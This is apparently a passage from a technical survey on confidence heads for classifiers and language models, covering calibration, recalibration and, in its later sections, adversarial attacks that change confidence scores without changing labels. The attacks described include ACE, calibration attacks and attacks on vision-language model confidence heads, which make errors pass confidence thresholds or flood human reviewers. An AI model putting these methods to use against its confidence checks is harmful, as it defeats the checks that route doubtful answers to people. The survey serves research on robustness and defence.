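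Nguyen and colleagues compared ORCA with softmax confidence based on each class's average attribute score. The version of ORCA that gives more weight to the highest-ranked attributes changed AUROC very little. With a vision transformer as the image encoder, AUROC went from 89.3% to 89.0% on CIFAR-10, from 82.5% to 83.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.8% to 80.9% on ImageNet. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, the share of errors also accepted fell from 58.8% to 52.7% on CIFAR-10 but rose slightly on ImageNet, from 71.3% to 71.7%.

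### Heads on language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token its own probability, so a long answer has no single softmax confidence. The usual substitutes combine values from each step, for example by averaging the tokens' log probabilities or the entropy at each step. A head that reads the hidden states is worth adding only if it ranks errors better than these scores.

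The choice of baseline matters because some of these scores are poor for reasons unrelated to hidden information about errors. Multiplying the probabilities penalizes long answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and 50 such tokens give 0.005. Averaging the logarithms removes this effect. Scores can also be low because a correct answer has more than one wording. If a model divides its probability equally between two wordings, neither can have a probability above 0.5, and a head that treated both wordings as the same answer could do better.

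A head can also get a high AUROC by scoring only the difficulty of the question, not the correctness of the answer. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard ones and gets 30 right. A head that gives every easy question one score and every hard question a lower one has an AUROC of 0.81 across all 200 questions, but only 0.50 within each group.

There are several ways to control for this:

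- **Grouping:** compute AUROC separately among questions of similar difficulty, or answers of similar length, and average the results.
- **Repeated answers:** have the model answer each question many times and compare only right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty fixed.
- **A simple rival:** train a small predictor on length and difficulty alone, then measure how much the hidden states add to it.

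Whether difficulty counts as a nuisance depends on how the head is used. A head that only detects hard questions is still useful for deciding which ones to send to a person, but it can't help choose the best of ten answers to the same question, because it would give all ten the same score.

The heads in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* missed errors more often on problems beyond the model's ability than on near misses. A head that only recognized hard problems should do the opposite, so these heads probably learned something besides difficulty. But the pattern is a problem for anyone relying on such a head, because warnings are most needed on problems the model cannot solve.

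## How well calibrated a head's output is

Whether a head's score can be read as a probability depends first on its training target. Two heads trained on different targets would give the same input different scores even if both had learned perfectly. Imperfect learning and changes in the data add error, but some labelled data can often correct much of it.

### What the score means under each target

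Take a group of inputs with the same features, on which the classifier is right with probability $\eta$. The head has to give the whole group one score $s$. With the correctness target, its average cross-entropy loss and the slope of that loss are

$$L(s) = -\eta \ln s - (1-\eta)\ln(1-s), \qquad L'(s) = \frac{s-\eta}{s(1-s)}$$

The slope is zero only at $s = \eta$, so the best score is the true probability of being right. Squared error on the same target has slope $2(s-\eta)$, so the same score minimizes it.

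Squared error on the true class probability is lowest at the average of that probability. Let $m$ be the softmax confidence, and let $r$ be the average probability that the correct class gets when the classifier is wrong. The best score is then

$$s = \eta\, m + (1-\eta)\, r$$

Suppose a classifier always gives its answer a probability of 0.90 but is right only 70% of the time, and gives the true class 0.05 when it is wrong. Its average true class probability is then 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645.

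| Score | Output | Gap from accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| Ideal head, correctness target | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Ideal head, true class probability | 0.645 | 0.055 | 0.213 |

More data or a larger network would not move the true-class head from 0.645 to 0.70, because 0.645 already minimises its loss.

The gap can be larger, and the score can be too low or too high. If a perfectly calibrated classifier assigns its answers a probability of 0.70, and the true class gets 0.20 when the classifier is wrong, the ideal true-class head outputs 0.55. The answers are right 70% of the time, so the softmax confidence is a better estimate of the probability of being correct. If a two-class classifier assigns its answers 0.60 but is right only 30% of the time, the ideal head outputs 0.46, which is well above the actual accuracy.

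The true-class target can even rank groups of inputs in the wrong order. Suppose the first example also includes a second group, where the classifier gives its answers a probability of 0.75, is right 75% of the time, and gives the true class 0.15 when it is wrong. The ideal true-class score for this group is 0.60, lower than the first group's 0.645, although the classifier is right more often on the second group.

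The choice of loss matters too. Absolute error is lowest at the median of the target, not the mean. In the first example the median true class probability is 0.90 and the median correctness target is 1, so a head trained with absolute error on either would give no warning of the errors. If the loss counts each error $w$ times, cross-entropy on the correctness target is lowest at

$$s = \frac{\eta}{\eta + w(1-\eta)}$$

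Lafon and colleagues' formula gives a weight of $w = 2.3$ for a batch with 10% errors. With that weight, an answer that is right 90% of the time gets a score of 0.80. Adding errors to the batches distorts scores in the same way. When $w$ is known and constant, multiplying a score's odds, $s/(1-s)$, by $w$ undoes the distortion.

Some scores cannot be read directly as probabilities. The hint method's score depends on the penalty for using hints, and SelectiveNet's depends on the target coverage.

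### Why real heads miss even their ideal

A head usually learns from the classifier's own training data, where the classifier is more accurate than on new data. The CIFAR-100 classifier of Corbière and colleagues was about 96% accurate on its training images and 66% accurate on held-out images. A correctness head that fitted the training images perfectly would give them an average score of about 0.96. If new images produced similar features, its scores on them would average about 0.3 too high. A head trained to predict the true-class probability has the same problem, because that probability is close to 1 for memorised images.

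Ranking measures don't detect calibration error. ConfidNet had nearly the same average precision whether it was trained on the training images or on held-out images, but this doesn't show which version was better calibrated. Corbière and colleagues compare ConfidNet with other methods by ranking and selective risk, and don't report calibration error in that comparison.

The shortage of errors also limits how precisely a head can learn a high probability. Suppose it has 500 training examples of a kind that the classifier gets wrong 2% of the time. The expected number of errors is ten, with a standard deviation of about three, so the observed error rate could easily be 1.4% or 2.6%. A flexible head can fit chance variation in much smaller groups too, where the relative error is larger.

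Even a head that learned the training distribution exactly can be miscalibrated on another one. The simplest change is in the error rate. If it rises from 10% to 40%, while right answers and errors each look the same as before, the odds of an error become six times as high. By the same formula with $w = 6$, answers that correctly scored 0.90 on the old data are now right only 60% of the time. In this case, knowing the new error rate is enough to correct every score. If the errors look different, the head needs new labelled examples.

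### Recalibrating on held-out data

Recalibration fits a function that maps the head's scores to observed accuracy, without changing the head itself. The function is fitted on labelled examples that neither the classifier nor the head was trained on. The common methods differ in how flexible this function is.

**Temperature scaling** turns the head's raw output $h$ into $\sigma(h/T)$. It needs little data because it fits only one parameter, $T$. But dividing by a positive $T$ does not change the sign of $h$, so the method cannot move a score across 0.5. It therefore cannot correct a head that outputs 0.60 for answers that are right 40% of the time.

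**Platt scaling** adds an offset and outputs $\sigma(ah+b)$. Suppose answers with $h = 0$ are right 40% of the time and answers with $h = 2$ are right 70% of the time. The raw scores are 0.50 and 0.88. Setting $a = 0.63$ and $b = -0.41$ corrects both, whereas temperature scaling would leave the first at 0.50.

**Beta calibration** has three parameters and works on the score itself:

$$s' = \sigma\big(a \ln s - b \ln(1-s) + c\big)$$

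Separate values of $a$ and $b$ let it stretch low and high scores by different amounts.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that accuracy should not fall as the score rises. It sorts the examples by score and averages neighbouring outcomes wherever they break that rule. If five answers in ascending order of score are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, the second and third break the rule, so the method averages them and the new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. This flexibility is useful with thousands of examples, but five are too few to justify scores of 0 or 1.

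**Histogram binning** groups the scores into intervals and replaces each score with the accuracy in its interval. It makes no assumption about the shape of the relationship between score and accuracy, but it needs enough examples in each interval to estimate the accuracy there.

Each of these methods can correct a score that is consistently too high or too low. A strictly increasing map keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot improve the ranking. Isotonic regression can create ties, which raise the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92 in the example with five answers, but it never moves a right answer above a wrong one that originally scored higher.

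This also limits how much a user can learn from a calibrated score. The two groups with true-class scores of 0.645 and 0.60 have accuracies of 70% and 75%. If the groups are the same size, isotonic regression gives both a score of 0.725, which is perfectly calibrated but no longer separates them. Better information about which answers are right has to come from the head or its features.

### Measured calibration on altered images

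Shao, Yang and Ren (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, trained a small network to calibrate a frozen classifier on altered images. The network takes the classifier's $K$ class scores as input, instead of its features, and has $K+1$ outputs, one for each class and one for any error. Its training label is the correct class if the classifier was right and the error class otherwise.

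Let $\mu_{\hat y}$ be the network's probability for the classifier's answer and $\mu_{\text{err}}$ its probability for the extra class. The confidence is one of two geometric means, whichever gives the lower calibration error on validation data:

$$1 - \sqrt{(1-\mu_{\hat y})\,\mu_{\text{err}}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{\mu_{\hat y}\,(1-\mu_{\text{err}})}$$

With plain cross-entropy, an ideal network would have $\mu_{\hat y} = \eta$ and $\mu_{\text{err}} = 1-\eta$, and both formulas would give $\eta$, so the extra class is another form of the correctness target. Shao and colleagues also weight the loss, which can shift the output away from $\eta$, and they choose the weights by calibration error as well.

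They tested the method on four altered versions of CIFAR-10 with 40,000 images each. Two contain images that were rotated, shifted and zoomed, mildly in one and strongly in the other. The third mixes in CIFAR-100 images, nearly all from classes the classifier doesn't have. In the fourth, half the images were altered by DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small change that flips the predicted label. The table gives the ECE in percent, with 20 bins, for a VGG-16 classifier. Scaling-binning combines Platt scaling with histogram binning, and Dirichlet calibration remaps all the class probabilities together.

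| Test images | Accuracy | Softmax | Temperature | Scaling-binning | Dirichlet | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly altered | 80 | 13.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Strongly altered | 62 | 28.2 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| Foreign images mixed in | 71 | 24.3 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 15.9 | 2.0 |
| Attacked images mixed in | 47 | 48.9 | 34.1 | 20.5 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Temperature scaling did worst on the mixtures, where many wrong answers had very high softmax confidence. It applies the same constant to every answer, so lowering the confidence of wrong answers also lowers the confidence of right ones. The small network can use the whole pattern of class scores, so it can treat right and wrong answers differently.

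Every calibration method in this comparison learned from 30,000 labelled images altered in the same way as the test images. The low errors therefore show what is possible with plenty of labels from the new data, but not how a head behaves when the data change without warning. The test with foreign images is also unusual because 70% of its images came from the classifier's own training set. The accuracy was 71%, close to that share, so the task was largely to tell memorised images from foreign ones.

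A version that needed fewer resources first learned from the mildly altered images. For each new collection, it then used 320 labelled images to refit one temperature and the last layer, and 200 more to tune its settings. Its ECEs were 3.1% with foreign images and 3.8% with attacked ones, far below those of temperature scaling. Yet it ranked answers worse than the original softmax confidence, with AUROCs of 0.894 and 0.872 compared with softmax's 0.923 on both collections. Someone who only needed to reject the least reliable answers would have done better with the softmax score, despite its bad calibration.

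For a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-100, the simpler method of temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the confidence head on both mildly altered images (1.6% against 3.3%) and strongly altered ones (2.1% against 3.9%).

Temperature scaling changed the ranking slightly in these tests, as it can with more than two classes. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 0.865 to 0.870 on mildly altered images and lowered it from 0.923 to 0.913 on the attacked collection.

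### A deployed invoice reader

The Finnish company Basware sells software that reads invoices and sends doubtful ones to a person. Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen (2023), in *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, added a confidence estimator to this software without changing the part that reads the invoices. That part consists of six models, each of which marks where on the page it finds a field such as the total or the tax.

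Five small networks, one for each important field, compare the six models' maps. A set of decision trees then combines the networks' features with other statistics to predict whether all five fields are correct, which is the correctness target applied to a whole document. Beta calibration turns this prediction into the final score.

Kivimäki and colleagues used 40% of about 240,000 invoices to train the networks, another 40% to train the trees, 10% to fit the beta calibration and 10% for testing. Few labelled datasets are large enough to split this way. They divided the test scores into 20 bins with equal numbers of invoices and computed a 95% confidence interval for the calibration gap in each. After calibration, every interval included zero, which they describe as near-perfect calibration.

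The new scores raised the share of invoices processed automatically from 65.6% to 73.2% at the precision the company already required. That gain comes from better ranking (the AUROC rose from 0.795 to 0.911). The calibration step only makes the threshold easier to choose and interpret.

The test invoices came from the same sample as the training ones, and all had one page and a known template. The study therefore shows good calibration on familiar documents. Kivimäki and colleagues argue that uncalibrated scores need a new threshold whenever the data shift or someone retrains the model. Calibration doesn't remove that work entirely, because the calibration map can also go out of date.

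### Heads on language models

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a head to predict from the question alone whether a language model would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that were right as the target for the head's score. Unlike the heads on frozen classifiers, this one was fine-tuned together with the whole language model.

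The score is an expected success rate, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that named numbers at random would be right about 75% of the time, so a score of 0.75 would be well calibrated.

On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the larger heads were very well calibrated after training on other TriviaQA questions. On other tasks they were often poorly calibrated, and mostly underconfident. The table compares two heads on 52-billion-parameter models, one trained only on trivia and the other on the first four tasks listed. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LAMBADA task is to predict the last word of a passage.

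| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic results show most clearly that a head can rank questions well and still be poorly calibrated. The head trained only on trivia was better at ranking arithmetic questions than trivia questions, but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 or less that a constant score of 0.5 would get.

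Broader training helped on every task, including GSM8K, where the trivia-only head was mostly underconfident but the broadly trained one was overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues note that the GSM8K Brier scores look better than they should, because the model failed most of the problems and low confidence was usually appropriate.

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) predicted whether a finished answer was correct. They compared a head on frozen hidden states with versions that also train low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the language model. They used about 20,000 graded answers, holding out 2,000 for temperature scaling. The tests covered 57 subjects, in multiple-choice or free-form format.

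The frozen head beat the untrained methods on multiple choice, but good results on free-form answers required the adapters. Training the adapters without a penalty for moving the model's predictions away from the original ones damaged calibration far more than ranking. Adding the penalty reduced the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised the AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%, so reporting AUROC alone would have hidden nearly all of the difference.

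Two of the methods used no trained head. Sampling ten answers and measuring how many agreed could give good calibration but ranked answers poorly. Prompting the model to output a confidence estimate ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained heads did, but was generally badly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

A low success rate can produce a large calibration error even when the head ranks answers well. In another test, LLaMA-2-7B was right only 3.2% of the time, and the head with adapters had an AUROC of 80.0% and an ECE of 46.4%. A constant score of 0.03 would have been almost perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between answers.

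### Predicting confidence before the answer

A confidence score produced before the answer can save the computation needed to generate that answer, but the head then has less information. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained linear heads on hidden states taken from five open models before and after they answered. Another head, called distilled, is trained to predict the after-answer head's score from the hidden state before the answer.

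Suppose the later head outputs the true probability that the classifier is right. An ideal early head distilled from it would learn the average of that output over questions with the same early state, which is the probability of being right given that state. An ideal early head trained directly on correctness would learn the same probability. Any benefit of distillation must then come from easier learning, and a graded target is less noisy than a label of 0 or 1.

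The table gives the ECE in percent, with ten bins, for heads that trained on 600 examples per domain.

| Domain | Before the answer | Distilled | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 15.6 | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| Logic | 23.1 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 25.0 | 22.4 |

Distillation closed much of the gap, but all these errors are large. Even the best head on mathematics was off by 22 points on average. The heads were still better calibrated than the confidence the same models stated in words. The best heads' ECE was 17 to 18 points lower on factual questions, but only one point lower on mathematics when confidence was estimated before the answer.

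Kale also reports that distilled heads did better than directly trained ones with as few as 25 examples. That comparison makes distillation look better than it is, because the later head that supplied the targets had been trained on the full set of labels.

Calibration worsened on new datasets from the same domain. Averaged over the five models and three domains, with 500 training examples, distilled heads had an ECE of about 19% on the dataset they were trained on and 27% on a new one. Heads trained directly on correctness had an ECE of about 23% and 31%. Distilled heads had no consistent advantage when they were trained in one domain, such as factual recall, and tested in another, such as mathematics.

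Even the results on familiar datasets may not carry over to ordinary use. Kale chose the examples so that between 35% and 65% of the answers were right. A model that is right 90% of the time in practice makes errors much less often, so the scores would need adjusting.

### Code, where calibration is still unmeasured

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, evaluated heads that predict whether a model's program will pass its tests, changing either the programming language or the benchmark between training and testing. They measured only AUROC, not calibration, so their results cannot show whether a score of 0.8 still means an 80% chance of passing after such a change.

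When the programming language changed, the AUROC of a linear head on Qwen3-Coder-30B fell from 0.878 to 0.790, while that of the model's own output probability stayed at about 0.76. Recalibrating the head with an increasing map fitted on the new language could correct its average score but couldn't restore the lost ranking accuracy, because such a map keeps the scores in the same order.

The pass rates suggest that calibration would suffer as well. For gpt-oss-20b, 80.4% of programs passed on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, and 45.8% passed on BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks. ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between the average score and the accuracy. If a head was well calibrated on the competition problems, its average score would therefore have to be about 35 points lower on the practical tasks for a low ECE to be possible.

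## Attacks that change the confidence and leave the label

A new dataset can shift a head's scores by accident, but an attacker can shift them deliberately by altering each input until correct answers score low and wrong ones score high. The classifier's answers may not change, but the scores are no longer a reliable guide to which answers are correct.

### The attacker's aims

Someone who attacks a selective classifier can have any of three aims:

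- **Make a wrong answer look sure.** The system accepts an error that it would have passed to a person.
- **Make a right answer look doubtful.** The system rejects a good answer, and enough of these rejections can overwhelm the people who review them.
- **Change the label and keep the confidence high.** The system accepts an error that the attacker has created.

In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) treat false certainty as a threat to a system's integrity and false doubt as a threat to its availability. They imagine an attacker who makes a hospital's model uncertain about every patient, so that the hospital orders unnecessary tests. The attacker needs no medical knowledge, because the attack does not distinguish between patients.

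*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) illustrates two of the aims with one photograph of a Samoyed dog. A perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ made a ResNet-50 classifier label the dog "Eskimo" with 76% confidence. Another perturbation of the same size kept the correct label but reduced its confidence to 2.3%. Softmax confidence can fall that far because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the top class can have a probability only slightly above 0.1%. A separate confidence head has no such lower limit.

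### Why small perturbations are enough

An attacker can spoil a confidence ranking by making a wrong answer score above a right one, without pushing either input across the boundary between two classes, as changing a label would require. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a right answer a lead of 2 in the class scores (a softmax confidence of 0.88) and a wrong answer a lead of 1 (0.73). The attacker would have to reduce the right answer's lead by more than 2 to change its label, but can reverse the ranking by lowering that lead and raising the wrong answer's by just over 0.5 each, so that they pass each other at a confidence of about 0.82.

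An attack on the confidence ranking can also partly succeed. Each wrong prediction that moves above a correct one makes the ranking worse, whereas an attack on the label fails unless the perturbation crosses the class boundary.

Overall accuracy does not reveal the attack, because every predicted label stays the same. Galil and El-Yaniv describe a lender that approves the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender could raise the model's confidence in its wrong predictions that certain applicants will repay. An attack that changed the labels would increase the model's error rate, which might alert the lender. It might also fail to reach the lender's confidence threshold, because an input pushed just across the decision boundary usually has low softmax confidence. The lender could detect the confidence attack by checking the model's accuracy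 on approved applicants, but only once borrowers stop paying.

### ACE

Galil and El-Yaniv call their method ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. It takes one step along the gradient of the confidence score $s$, and the direction depends on whether the classifier is right:

$$\tilde{x} = \begin{cases} x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x)\big) & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x)\big) & \text{if } f(x) \ne y \end{cases}$$

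If the step changes the label, ACE halves $\varepsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times. If no step keeps the label, it returns the original image.

The formula contains the true label $y$, which a real attacker may not have. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model to guess it. Some attackers would not need the label. For example, someone who wants the lender to approve bad loans can raise the confidence of every approval and lower the confidence of every refusal.

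They tested ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. In the black-box version, ten substitute ResNet50 networks supplied the gradient. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, with softmax confidence as the score and $\varepsilon = 0.005$. The last two columns are computed from each network's error rate $e$. A random ranking has an AURC of about $e$, and the worst possible ranking, which puts every error first, has an AURC of $e(1 - \ln e)$.

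| Network | Accuracy | No attack | Black-box | White-box | Random ranking | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 436.9 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 69.1 | 185.1 | 553.3 | 223 | 558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 89.7 | 236.9 | 624.8 | 282 | 638 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 66.8 | 209.8 | 521.6 | 229 | 566 |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 80.5 | 207.8 | 572.3 | 265 | 617 |

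Accuracy did not change in any case. The white-box attack came close to the worst possible ranking on all five networks. On EfficientNetB0, almost all of the 20% most confident answers were wrong.

The black-box attack on ResNet50 made the scores rank answers much worse than chance, but this result overstates the attack's strength because the attacker's ten networks had the same design as the target. On the other four networks, the attacked scores still ranked answers somewhat better than chance. When $\varepsilon$ rose to 0.05, the scores ranked answers worse than chance on all four.

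A perturbation of $\varepsilon = 0.005$ is little more than one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, where neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. Galil and El-Yaniv also report that at $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ the white-box attack raised ResNet50's AURC to 269. Saving the image as an 8-bit file would round away most of a change that small, so it is useful only to an attacker who can feed numbers directly into the network.

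Averaging several networks weakened the attack but did not stop it. With ten ResNet50 networks and a white-box attacker, AURC rose from 63 to 134 at $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ and to 511 at 0.005.

### ACE against SelectiveNet

Softmax confidence depends directly on the class scores, so an attacker can change it. SelectiveNet is a better test for confidence heads because its selection head is a separate output trained together with the classifier. Galil and El-Yaniv trained two SelectiveNets on CIFAR-10 for a target coverage of 70% and attacked each in two ways. The direct attack followed the gradient of the selection head's score, while the indirect attack followed the gradient of the softmax confidence. In both cases, the selection head decided which answers to accept.

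The table shows the results for $\varepsilon = 0.005$. The selective risks are published figures, and the error counts, out of 10,000 test images, are calculated from them.

| Encoder and attack | Selective risk | Errors accepted | Errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, no attack | 0.67% | 52 | 646 |
| VGG-16, selection head attacked | 7.72% | 601 | 646 |
| VGG-16, softmax attacked | 8.29% | 645 | 646 |
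| ResNet-18, no attack | 0.12% | 8 | 517 |
| ResNet-18, selection head attacked | 7.47% | 484 | 517 |
| ResNet-18, softmax attacked | 7.96% | 516 | 517 |

Under the softmax attack, the selection head accepted essentially every image that the VGG-16 network misclassified. The network misclassifies 6.46% of all images, and the head accepted 77.8% of all images. If every misclassified image were accepted, the risk would be 6.46/77.8, or 8.3%, which is the highest value possible here. The measured risk was 8.29%.

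These figures assume the same coverage as before the attack. A deployed system would instead keep its threshold fixed, and the attack would also push some correct answers below it. The system would then answer fewer inputs, and the error rate among those answers could rise well above 8.3%.

The softmax attack works on the selection head because both outputs read the same features. Changing the pixels to raise the winning class's probability also changes the encoder's output from $z$ to $z + \Delta z$, and the head receives the changed features. To a first approximation, its raw output moves by

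$$\Delta h \approx \nabla_z h(z) \cdot \Delta z$$

The head would be unaffected only if this product were zero, meaning that its output did not depend on the features the attack had moved. A useful head almost certainly depends on them. Clear evidence for one class is among the best signs that an answer is right, so the head learns in training to score such features highly, and the attack creates false evidence of the same kind.

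Keeping the head secret is a weak defence, because an attacker who knows only the classifier can still defeat a head that uses the same encoder.

It is less clear why the softmax attack did slightly more damage than the direct one. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that softmax gives the attacker better control over the distance to the class boundary. ACE also takes only one step, so the direct attack is weaker if the head's gradient at the original image is a poor guide to how confidence changes further away. With many steps, the direct attack might do more damage. At $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ the two attacks differed very little, with a risk of 1.63% for both on the VGG-16 network, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kinds of head are hardest to attack.

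### Attacks on calibration

ACE aims at the ranking of answers. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, aim at the numbers themselves and distinguish four attacks, all of which keep the label fixed:

- **Underconfidence** narrows the gap between the probabilities of the two leading classes.
- **Overconfidence** pushes the winning class's probability towards 1.
- **Maximum miscalibration** applies overconfidence to wrong answers and underconfidence to right ones, like ACE.
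- **Random confidence** picks a random target for each image and moves its confidence towards it.

Only maximum miscalibration requires the true labels. Random confidence is meant to be harder to spot, because the resulting scores look less extreme.

The main experiments use a black-box method that proposes a change to the image, checks the new class probabilities, and keeps the change if it helps the attack and leaves the predicted label unchanged. This attacker needs more information than the one in ACE's black-box test, who saw only labels. The table gives CIFAR-100 results for a ResNet-50 (88.1% accurate) and a vision transformer (93.5% accurate).

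| Attack | ResNet-50, ECE | ResNet-50, mean confidence | Transformer, ECE | Transformer, mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | 0.064 | 0.882 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 0.572 | 0.404 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 0.043 | 0.974 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 0.616 | 0.431 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.549 | 0.471 |

Overconfidence adds little to the ECE of an accurate classifier, so ECE is a poor measure of the damage the attack does. If every score were 1, the ECE would equal the error rate, which is about 0.12 for the ResNet. The attack improved the transformer's calibration because the transformer had been underconfident. But with a mean confidence of 0.97 or more, few answers fall below any reasonable threshold, so the system would accept nearly all of its errors.

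Obadinma and colleagues prove that a maximum miscalibration attack cannot raise the ECE above $1 - A/K$, where $A$ is the accuracy and $K$ the number of classes. In the worst case, each wrong answer has confidence 1 and contributes 1, while each right answer has the lowest confidence that keeps its label, $1/K$, and contributes $1 - 1/K$. The limit for the ResNet is 0.99, far above the ECE of 0.606, so a stronger attack may be possible.

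Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. Starting from images with about 90% confidence, the attack on the ResNet needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten points and 36.5 to push it towards 100%. On the transformer, the averages were 20 and 884. The shape of the softmax function probably explains much of this. Going from 0.90 to 0.80 changes the odds from 9 to 4, but going from 0.90 to 0.99 changes them from 9 to 99, which takes about three times as large a shift in the class scores. Flooding reviewers with doubtful cases may therefore be the easiest attack, since it takes few queries and doesn't need the true labels.

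Detectors built for ordinary adversarial images often did worse against attacks that change the confidence and leave the label. One detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from the training data, had an AUROC of 99.8% against the ordinary black-box attack on CIFAR-100, 90.2% against the underconfidence attack and 78.1% against the overconfidence attack. On traffic signs, however, the best detector still had an AUROC of 99% against the white-box maximum miscalibration attack.

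### What recalibration can repair

Obadinma and colleagues tested whether recalibration protects a classifier against the maximum miscalibration attack. The table gives the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 before and after the attack. Spline calibration fits a flexible curve from score to accuracy, and AAA is a defence that adjusts a trained classifier's outputs.

| Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
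|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Spline calibration | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| AAA | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling and splines improved calibration on clean images but made it slightly worse on attacked ones. Both learn a fixed correction from clean data, and that correction depends on a link between score and accuracy that the attack removes.

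The researchers' own defence, compression scaling, maps low scores into a narrow band of high ones. They reason that an accurate classifier is usually right and that the attack does most of its harm by lowering scores. This reduces the ECE, but it keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot repair the ranking. A low ECE after an attack is therefore reassuring only if the AUROC has also stayed high.

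Galil and El-Yaniv saw no significant gain from ordinary adversarial training, but Ledda and colleagues argue that it does make confidence more robust.

### Heads on vision-language models

In the most thorough recent test, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four open models (2 to 12 billion parameters) that answer questions about images. They changed only the image, by at most 8/255 per pixel value, and required the model's answer to stay the same, character for character. Unlike ACE, their attack takes many small steps. They saved each final image in 8-bit form before checking the answer again.

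Two of the seven confidence scores attacked come from small networks that take the frozen model's hidden states as input. One uses the state just before the answer begins, and the other uses the state at the last word of the answer. The table gives their AUROCs on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Before-answer head, no attack | Labels known | Labels unknown | After-answer head, no attack | Labels known | Labels unknown |
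|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.814 | 0.021 | 0.293 | 0.813 | 0.017 | 0.288 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.779 | 0.009 | 0.390 | 0.809 | 0.013 | 0.316 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.825 | 0.009 | 0.351 | 0.851 | 0.007 | 0.303 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.790 | 0.100 | 0.442 | 0.808 | 0.074 | 0.422 |

The figures near zero measure how far an attacker can move the scores compared with the gaps between them. An attacker who knows the labels lowers the confidence of every right answer and raises that of every wrong one, so even a score that contained no information before the attack would produce a figure near zero if the attacker could move it far enough.

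The attack without labels is closer to what a real attacker could do. It uses the head's clean score to guess whether each answer is right, then lowers high scores and raises low ones. On InternVL, it reduced the first head's AUROC from 0.814 to 0.293, where a complete reversal of the ranking would give about 0.19 (1 − 0.814). The attack is more dangerous against a better head, because that head's clean scores are a better guide to which answers are right.

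Khanmohammadi and colleagues also simulated a deployed system with a fixed threshold. They used a head that combines several hidden-state signals and set the threshold so that the head accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Then they attacked the probability of the answer's words instead of the head, much as the indirect attack on SelectiveNet targeted softmax. In the worst case, the head accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had rejected before the attack. For InternVL on a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. After adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong, they found that in 8 of 12 settings the attacked system was less accurate than one that accepted every answer. When they attacked the head itself, this happened in all 12.

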